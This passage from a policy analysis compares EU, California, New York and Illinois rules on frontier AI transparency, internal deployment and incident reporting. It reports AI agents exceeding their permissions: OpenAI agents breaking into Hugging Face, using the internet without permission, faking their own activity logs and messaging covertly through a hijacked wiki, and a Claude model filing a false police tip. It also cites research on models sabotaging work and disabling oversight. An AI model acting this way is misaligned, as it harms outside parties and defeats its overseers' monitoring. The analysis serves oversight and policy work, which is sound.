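The EU and California have different ways of correcting a threshold that no longer fits. In the EU, the AI Office can designate models below the threshold, which could bring an efficient but dangerous model under the rules. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter were more worried that the threshold would cover too many models. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them far from the frontier.

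California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. Kaplan's disclosure gives the department a strong reason to recommend one in its first review. A lower threshold would be the simplest fix, though it would also cover older and weaker models. The state could instead require a large frontier developer to report on its most capable models regardless of how it trained them, as the EU's Code does for its six-monthly updates.

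### Penalties

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, depending on how serious the violation is. The violations are failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the framework. A good-faith statement that was reasonable at the time is not a violation. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

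The two newer laws also require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the regulator's costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current statement. Unlike a licensing body, the regulator does not decide whether the model is safe enough. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any payments owed.

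The EU's fines are much larger. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its turnover, for a single violation. The state could allege several violations, and a lawsuit from the attorney general would bring bad publicity and force the company to defend its conduct in court. Even so, a state fine alone is unlikely to deter a company that stands to earn billions from an early release.

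### OpenAI's two frameworks

Under these laws, a company that breaks its own safety framework now risks a fine as well as embarrassment. That should make companies more careful to keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A lawyer may well suggest replacing "we will have outside experts test every model" with "we may consult outside experts." SB 53 permits either wording because it requires companies to describe their approach but sets no minimum.

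Critics of OpenAI believe that this has already happened. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, alongside its Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new document "a watered-down version" of the old one and identifies four differences:

- The Preparedness Framework includes a commitment to stop developing a model further once OpenAI finds that it has reached a Critical capability. The newer framework does not.
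- The Preparedness Framework provides for third parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards. The newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".
- The Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The newer one does not give it that role.
- The Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI uses internally. The newer one mostly concerns models that it releases.

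OpenAI wrote the newer document specifically to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code, as Not For Private Gain acknowledges, and the Preparedness Framework remains in effect. This arrangement may be innocent, since a company subject to two legal regimes may want a document that follows their requirements closely, and may keep its more ambitious policies elsewhere so it can revise them freely. OpenAI's training pause over Astra would also be hard to explain if the company no longer took the older framework seriously.

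But the arrangement probably reduces what the state can enforce. If the Frontier Governance Framework is the one that counts under SB 53, OpenAI can break a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework without violating its legal framework. California could argue that the older Preparedness Framework also meets the law's definition of a frontier AI framework, which is broad enough to cover any documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk. It could also use the ban on misleading statements if OpenAI claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework when it was not. Neither argument is certain to succeed, and a promise that OpenAI made sincerely and later abandoned might not count as a false statement.

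There are also limits to how far a company can weaken the legal document. SB 53 requires a framework to address risks from internal use, so one that omitted them entirely would not comply. The EU's Code requires independent evaluators for new frontier models, unless the model is about as safe as an existing one or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it would still have that duty in Europe despite the words "may solicit".

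OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated the framework for 17 months, according to Not For Private Gain. The framework was also supposed to specify safeguards for Critical models before OpenAI built one, but OpenAI did not announce that it would update the framework until August, after it had concluded that Astra might have reached that level. SB 53 requires companies to review their frameworks every year, but they can do so without changing anything.

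Not For Private Gain mentions a claim that OpenAI violated California's AI safety laws by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It attributes the claim to others and does not argue for it, so the mention is weak evidence that OpenAI broke the law. It also cites the release as a reason to doubt OpenAI's compliance with the Preparedness Framework.

To win such a case under SB 53, the attorney general would probably have to show that the model was a frontier model, that the promise appeared in the document that served as OpenAI's legal framework when it released the model, and that OpenAI broke the promise as written. Whether the model counts as a frontier model depends on how much computing power OpenAI used, and a broken promise is harder to prove when the wording is vague. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, though OpenAI's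 critics can send the attorney general their evidence.

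## Reports on models used inside the company

Most of the documents described so far are due when a model goes on sale. Suppose Heron's developer never sells it, but uses it to write code for the company's training system, produce practice problems for the next model and grade that model's answers. Under the state laws, the public would see no transparency report until the company released the next model, which would already have been trained using Heron's work.

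### Why release is too late

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a flawed or compromised model could distort safety research, write weaknesses into the company's code or poison the training data of later models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) is most concerned about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It cites experiments in which models introduced subtle mistakes into their answers and tried to disable their oversight mechanisms. These experiments show that models can behave this way, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary work.

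Anthropic has described a similar danger, in which AI systems improve themselves and only computing power limits the pace. The Decoder quotes the company's warning that rare cases of misbehaviour could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Barnett adds that running a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress without another huge training run. A government that watched only for releases or large training runs could miss this progress.

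Companies may also never release some models. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of their most capable systems in-house, possibly for as long as those systems are in use, because a company that leads in automated research can use it to extend its lead. A reporting duty that begins at release would never apply to models that stay in-house.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could slow the feedback loop. AI could also make research easier to oversee, since AI systems leave detailed logs and companies can monitor them constantly in ways that human staff would not accept. But outsiders can't tell whether either is happening without data from inside the companies, which is a reason to require reports.

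### What the law requires now

SB 53 has one duty designed for this problem. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing (quoted in Kodama and Chen). A developer could therefore choose a six-month schedule and argue that it was reasonable.

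The word "any" may also let a company that carried out no new assessment during a quarter argue that it had nothing to summarise. The company could not ignore the subject altogether, because its published framework must explain how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. But SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain, so the following might be enough: "We assessed our internal use of frontier models this quarter and judged the catastrophic risk to be low. Our safeguards worked as our framework describes."

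Kwon and Casper identify further gaps in SB 53, which New York's law shares. Companies must review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they use it, or how heavily the company relies on the results. The regulator receives summaries without the underlying test data, and neither law gives it an independent way to verify the summaries.

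The EU's Code is a little more specific about content. Measure 7.1 requires a model report to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Charnock and colleagues point out that the measure still doesn't specify what information the company must give. A statement such as "We use the model for coding and for evaluating other models" might be enough to comply.

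The larger problem in Europe is timing, because a company must send the AI Office a model report only when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper note that for a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly sees the company's framework, which describes its general procedures.

The EU's rules may reach further, though the legal argument for this is untested. The AI Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and one of the Act's recitals treats a model built into such a system as if it were on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that this reading would cover most models that do operational work inside a company. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but they doubt that speeding up commercial model development would qualify.

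A US federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would let officials request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on deploying a model without complying would not apply to a model used only internally.

### What a fuller report would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for developers to answer about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They would apply it to any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's training systems, even if the public can also use the model. This scope is broader than Kwon and Casper's definition of internal deployment, and it makes sense here because a model that corrupts a training run does the same damage whether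 or not customers can also use it.

Under capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, for example whether one is a fine-tuned version of another. It would give the internal models' scores on a few tests relevant to automating AI research and describe any large differences from public models in areas such as hacking. It would report the share of its computing power for running AI internally that goes to models doing privileged tasks.

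If Heron came from the same family as a public model, a regulator could infer what safety training it had probably received. If it was much better at hacking than any model on sale, the regulator would know that defenders had not yet faced a model like it. But rivals could also use these details to learn about a new training run long before release. If a company disclosed that it had moved a large share of its computing power to automated research, its competitors might feel compelled to do the same.

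The test scores are probably the least useful of these items. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some of their suggested tests are hard to run reliably and that the best models may soon score too high for the results to distinguish between them. Officials would learn more from a plain description of what the internal model can do that public ones can't.

On usage, the developer would report which tasks the models do and how long they usually work without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days). It would also report what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how. Suppose Heron worked unsupervised for two days at a time and experts reviewed 30% of its changes to the pipeline. A regulator could infer that a serious error might spread widely before anyone noticed it. This information could also reveal valuable working methods to competitors,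 or attract criticism if people think the company relies too heavily on AI.

A high review rate may be less reassuring than it looks. If Heron produced ten times as much code and the company hired no more reviewers, the company could still review every change by spending a tenth of the time on each. Charnock and colleagues are right to ask how changes are reviewed as well as what proportion are reviewed.

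The developer would describe its safety mitigations by listing its monitoring systems, its logs and the points at which a person must approve an action. It would say whether it had tested these safeguards by trying to get a model to evade them. It would also report how the model scored on tests of misaligned behaviour and of whether people can follow its reasoning. A regulator could use these answers to judge how likely the company would be to notice if Heron misbehaved.

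This is the most dangerous part of the report to publish, because it could show a thief or a misaligned model how to avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues distinguish training methods that shape a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch violations. A company can usually describe the training methods without exposing a weakness, but it may need to keep the details of the safeguards secret.

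The governance questions cover which uses the company prohibits, who has access to the models, which behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond if it sees them. They also cover staff rules, channels for raising concerns and how often the company reviews all this. A long access list might suggest a greater risk of theft by an employee, while a very short one might mean that a few people control a powerful system with little scrutiny.

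Anthropic has already disclosed one such detail, a 24-hour period for testing the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before staff could use the model widely. A regulator could reasonably ask what Anthropic expected to find in a day and who could have extended the period. Charnock and colleagues also see a risk in publishing such details, because a company might cite a competitor's weaker practices as a reason not to improve its own.

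Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four items if developers won't answer everything: which behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond to them, how internal models differ from public ones, which safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training pipeline experts review. This is a sensible minimum, but it leaves out how long models work unsupervised, which seems almost as important and should be easy to report.

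### When the duty should start

Stix and colleagues propose earlier reporting than Charnock and colleagues do. Before employees start using a new model, the company would prepare a system card describing the model's abilities and the safety work done on it. Those employees and selected government agencies would receive the card, along with the rules on who may use the model and for what. If national security were at stake, the agencies could also receive test results and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

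A report before first use would give officials the most time, but a company may have no clear first use to report. Kwon and Casper observe that an experimental model can gradually become something staff rely on every day. They suggest basing the duty to report on the model's role, such as whether the company depends on its work or has given it access to sensitive systems. Another option is a limit on the total computing power the company uses to run the model, which would be easier to check but might not reflect the danger well. They also suggest adding test data and methods to California's quarterly summaries.

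A company could do both by sending a short card when it first gives a model a privileged task, then answering Charnock and colleagues' questions at regular intervals. Officials would learn early that Heron existed and could follow how its role changed.

### Measuring how much research AI does

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, which draw on experiments, staff surveys, operational records and company accounts. They suggest that governments develop confidential reporting for four of them:

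- how far AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run;
- the number and severity of incidents in which AI tried to subvert the company's research;
- how the company divides its computing power between activities;
- the share of its research spending that goes on computing power.

The last of these is the simplest to calculate. If a company spends $6 billion on computing power for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, computing's share of spending is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. If computing costs rise to $9 billion the next year and the rest stays the same, the share rises to 9 ÷ 11, or about 82%. The increase may have happened because AI took over work that the company would otherwise have hired people to do, or only because chips became more expensive or the company did a larger training run. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics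 together.

A regulator would learn more about how dangerous a particular model might be from Charnock and colleagues' questions, but could use these metrics to see whether a company's dependence on AI was growing. Most of the metrics are lagging indicators, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, so officials might not see a worrying trend until it was late to act. Progress could also depend on one task that only people can do, such as setting the direction of research. If AI learned to do that task, research might speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

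Anthropic's public figures for 2026 depend heavily on the choice of metric. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and a report in The Decoder covered the same Anthropic publication, but The Decoder's headline put the share at over 90%. A regulator would need to know which code each figure counted. The Next Web also described an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research, in which Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

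Other measures suggest less automation. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic disclosure that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive on average. Yet according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast.

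These statements could all be true, because employees may finish their own tasks four times as fast and then wait for computing power or for a decision about what to try next. But if the law only required companies to report how automated their research is, Anthropic could honestly choose an answer that sounded alarming or modest. Anthropic also produced all of these figures itself.

OpenAI has described how it uses Codex, its coding agent, but has not said what share of the work it does. Charnock and colleagues quote the company's statement that its researchers used Codex "to monitor and debug the training run" for new versions of Codex. A regulator can learn from this that the model had a role in building its successors, but not how large the role was or how closely people checked the work. If companies used the same definitions, their answers would be comparable, and officials could publish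 industry-wide totals without exposing any one company.

### Protecting secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private, so the usual proposal is tiered disclosure, in which the public, the regulator and an auditor each see a different amount. Charnock and colleagues propose short public summaries, with confidential details for regulators and trusted outside evaluators. Stix and colleagues would tell the public even less about internal models, partly to avoid encouraging a race, but would have the company publish an outline of how it governs them.

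Suppose Heron's developer tested its monitoring system by instructing Heron to sabotage experiments, and the system caught 92 of 100 attempts. The company could state in its public summary that it had run such a test and was fixing the weaknesses it found. Its confidential report could give the 92% figure, describe the kinds of sabotage the system missed and set a date for the repairs. An auditor could examine the eight missed attempts on the company's own computers, so the company wouldn't have to send out a written guide to evading the system.

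The company could also delay publication of commercially sensitive facts, such as which model family Heron belongs to, until rivals could gain little from them. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals have long combined confidential reporting with close supervision. Tiering therefore answers most of the trade-secret objection, provided the regulator can protect what it receives. Leaks become more likely as more people see the reports, and California's law lets officials pass some of them to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies.

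Tiering doesn't ensure that reports are accurate. If the company left Heron's worst behaviour out of its confidential report, the public summary would omit it too. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports create a written record that regulators can use against them later. This seems too optimistic, because the record helps only if someone discovers the truth. For a model that never leaves the company, that may require an employee to come forward or an outsider to gain access.

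Keeping reports secret also does not remove a company's incentive to avoid looking for problems. Secrecy protects it from bad headlines, but a regulator may still object to what it reads. The more officials keep private, the harder it is for the public to tell whether they acted on a warning.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

METR tracks AI progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the growth over a delay of *t* months is:

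growth = 2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

For a three-month delay, the formula gives 2^0.83, or about 1.8. The table applies it to a company whose best internal model starts with a time horizon of 20 hours.

| Delay | Growth | New time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.1 times | 22 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 36 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 63 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | About 200 hours |

By the time a quarterly summary is due for replacement, the company's best model may be able to handle tasks nearly twice as long. The test results may also have been old when the company filed them. If the company ran its tests in mid-November and filed on 1 January, the results would be four and a half months old by the end of March, and the formula gives growth of about 2.4 times over that period.

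This calculation is only a rough guide. METR's trend combines many models, while a single company may make little progress for weeks and then improve sharply with a new one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers, and might not extend to other skills. The formula is therefore probably more informative about automated research than about skills such as manipulation. Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to the time horizon. Doubling the horizon might make no difference, or it might be just enough for the model to complete an attack it previously abandoned halfway.

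An event-triggered report can shorten the delay. Suppose Heron's developer files its quarterly summary on 1 January. On 10 January it lets Heron launch training runs without approval, and that week Heron's hacking scores jump. California might not hear about either change until the next quarterly summary on 1 April, 81 days after the first change. If the law required a report within 15 days of a significant change, the state would hear by about 25 January.

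It is hard to decide what counts as significant, and both the EU's Code and the state laws largely leave that decision to the company. Small changes can add up, as they can with models on sale. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February, with new training, tools and tasks.

One remedy would be to compare the model with the version in the last report instead of yesterday's version. If a rule required a new report after a 25% increase in time horizon, a company would have to file one after about five weeks at METR's rate, however small the daily changes were. Legislators might need to choose a larger threshold, because tests may not be precise enough to detect a 25% increase.

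*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that technical teams in a hypothetical government-run project report to its leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. A regulator could use the same combination of triggers. Effective computing power takes account of better algorithms as well as more chips. At the time, OpenAI's framework called for new tests after every doubling of effective computing power, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one.

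Hastings-Woodhouse would also require teams to report an ability well before it reached the level at which the project must pause. Early reporting matters more as progress speeds up. If the company had to report Heron's hacking ability only once it became unacceptable, officials would have no time to prepare.

Charnock and colleagues would require a report after any significant change in how a company uses its internal models, or after 90 days, whichever came first. They also draw on a proposal from Delaney and colleagues that a report's length should depend on how much the risk has changed. A company could reaffirm its last safety case in a few pages if the risk had barely changed that quarter, but would have to write a full report if the risk had risen sharply. This would limit the paperwork, although frequent changes might still tempt companies to rush their reports.

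Regular reports are still necessary even with good triggers. The regulator knows something is wrong when a quarterly report doesn't arrive, but when no event-triggered report arrives, it can't tell whether nothing happened or the company missed or concealed an event. Each quarterly report could therefore include a signed statement that no unreported trigger has occurred. A company that had hidden a jump in Heron's abilities would then have to make a false statement to the state instead of staying silent.

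## Reports of incidents and near misses

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, so officials can compare it with the developer's own assessment of risks in its quarterly summaries.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury or damage to property. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It would be an incident if Heron broke out of a test and shut down a hospital's computers, and a near miss if an engineer cut it off before it reached the hospital. Both events could have the same cause, so a regulator might learn as much from the near miss, without any patients being harmed.

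### Legal definitions and deadlines

The laws use narrower terms. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
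- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

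Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has suffered any harm.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that this definition covers only harm that has happened, even though the Act regulates AI according to risk.

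Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for meeting this requirement and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the types of incident to be reported.

| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
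| California | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
| New York (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

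The EU deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

California requires much less. A report must give the date and nature of the incident and state whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The public can't obtain these reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that, starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a report on the incidents it hears about.

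### The Hugging Face breach

Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during tests of their hacking skills. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI ran both as agents, meaning they could take many steps on their own with software tools.

The table shows who knew what and when, mostly according to OpenAI's technical report on the breach.

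| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run need not stop. | Security responders |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity caused an outage in an internal software service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. | Incident responders, but their leaders did not know about the message board |
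| 6–7 July | OpenAI reported a software flaw and resumed its hacking evaluations. | JFrog, the software's maker |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. | The public and law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. | Hugging Face |
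| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluations and trace the attack to its own agents. | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published theirs. | The public |

Eight weeks passed between the first signs and OpenAI's announcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement, so in this case authorities first heard about the attack from the victim. OpenAI accepts that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

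OpenAI published more than it had to. Its own report was 37 pages long and the outside report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company had also promised that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review.

The outside investigation had a narrow scope. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI and covers events from 26 June to 13 July. The signs in May fell outside that period. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore has independent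 evidence of the agents' behavior but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of what its staff did.

State officials may learn more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. By then, 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

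### Whether US law required a report

No US federal law generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, although members of Congress have introduced bills that would. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. Merken and Scarcella (2026) conclude in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in a test if there is no leak, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

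That left California's SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception clause could have applied. The state would have had to answer four questions:

- **Was either model a frontier model?** It would need to have taken more than 10^26 operations to train.
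- **Did it deceive OpenAI?** In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was unclear, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. That looks very much like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring.
- **Was the evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour?** Probably not. OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company.
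- **Did the behaviour demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because the damage was limited and a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in losses. But OpenAI's own report calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape", which a prosecutor could quote.

Snow's answer was defensible, but he gave it before the August reports came out, and a court could reasonably disagree. The larger problem is that a company has to settle all these questions before it knows whether it must report. As Arnold and Llerena observe, officials may need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk to the public.

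A legal duty to report would have added little in this case. OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents might be responsible, so a report to California would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company disclosed the incident publicly. The report could also have been much shorter than OpenAI's public statement. New York's law will require faster reports, but it defines an incident the same way, so companies could still argue that an event like this one doesn't count.

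### Whether EU law required a report

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, confirms that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. It is less clear whether OpenAI was required to notify them.

The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches seems to apply here. If the five days began on 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July to report. They may have begun earlier, because on 5 July responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service. If the responders understood that the agents were responsible, and if the compromise was serious enough to count as a breach, a report would have been due by 10 July, the day before agents got into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI could argue that a compromised test service is not a serious incident, and the Act's emphasis on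 harm would support that argument.

The main dispute is whether the duty to report covers the research model. That duty applies to models that a company has placed on the market, and OpenAI never put this one on sale. Under the Code, companies should track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act, so it probably can't create a duty for a model that the Act doesn't cover.

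Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement makes the Commission's case easier, because OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the breach to the AI Office if the research model had acted alone.

Lawyers also disagree about the Act's exemption for research. Some say it puts testing beyond the law's reach, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes OpenAI's test because it reached Hugging Face's servers. But legislators wrote the real-world exclusion for planned trials, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test isolated.

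OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three organisations during tests, both voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

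People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could make that case even if the companies reported on time, but it would still have to show that the research exemption doesn't apply. If it loses on that point, companies could treat much of what happens before release as outside the Act.

In a second OpenAI case, the company's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and has since filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. The Next Web notes that nobody has shown any measurable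 harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases of Claude acting on real websites in unintended ways. The site had marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

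No law clearly required Anthropic to report the tip sooner. Haiku is the smallest type of Claude model, so it may well fall below the states' computing threshold. Even if it doesn't, the state laws would not clearly apply, because nobody was injured and the model misled the police rather than its developer. In Europe, Anthropic could not say that the model was unreleased, because Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025, but the tip ended up in a spam folder and did not seriously harm anyone.

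This was probably less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. But a more convincing tip could have sent detectives to an innocent person's home, and the police could not correct for it until they knew an AI had written it.

The delay also exposes a weakness in every deadline in the table above. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that takes two months to notice one can still report on time, and a company with poor monitoring may never have to report. To fix this, legislators would have to require companies to look for incidents, for example by searching their agents' logs at regular intervals for any contact with outside systems. A shorter deadline would not help, because it would still begin only at discovery.

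### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI published its brief in September 2026, after the breach but before Anthropic disclosed the false tip. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to identify who is responsible for an agent.
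5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours.
7. Require companies to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Most of these proposals respond to something that went wrong in 2026. Requiring reports of incidents during training and evaluation would remove the dispute over unreleased models. An independent investigator with legal powers could have examined OpenAI's decisions in May and June, which METR and Redwood Research could not do. Better identification of AI agents might have helped Hugging Face, which knew that an agent had attacked it but not whose it was.

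Sharing lessons should also be fairly uncontroversial. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors" in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Companies are likely to resist near-miss reporting and welcome safe harbours, while their critics may do the opposite.

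### Near-miss reporting

A well-known aviation accident shows what can happen without near-miss reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same terrain. United warned its own pilots but had no national system for warning TWA's.

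AI developers are in a similar position. In the weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing. If OpenAI had reported the signs it saw in May and a regulator had warned the other companies, they might have checked their own tests sooner.

Whether a report would have helped Hugging Face depends on the deadline. The table shows when reports would have been due if the law had covered near misses and OpenAI's staff had recognised each sign as one.

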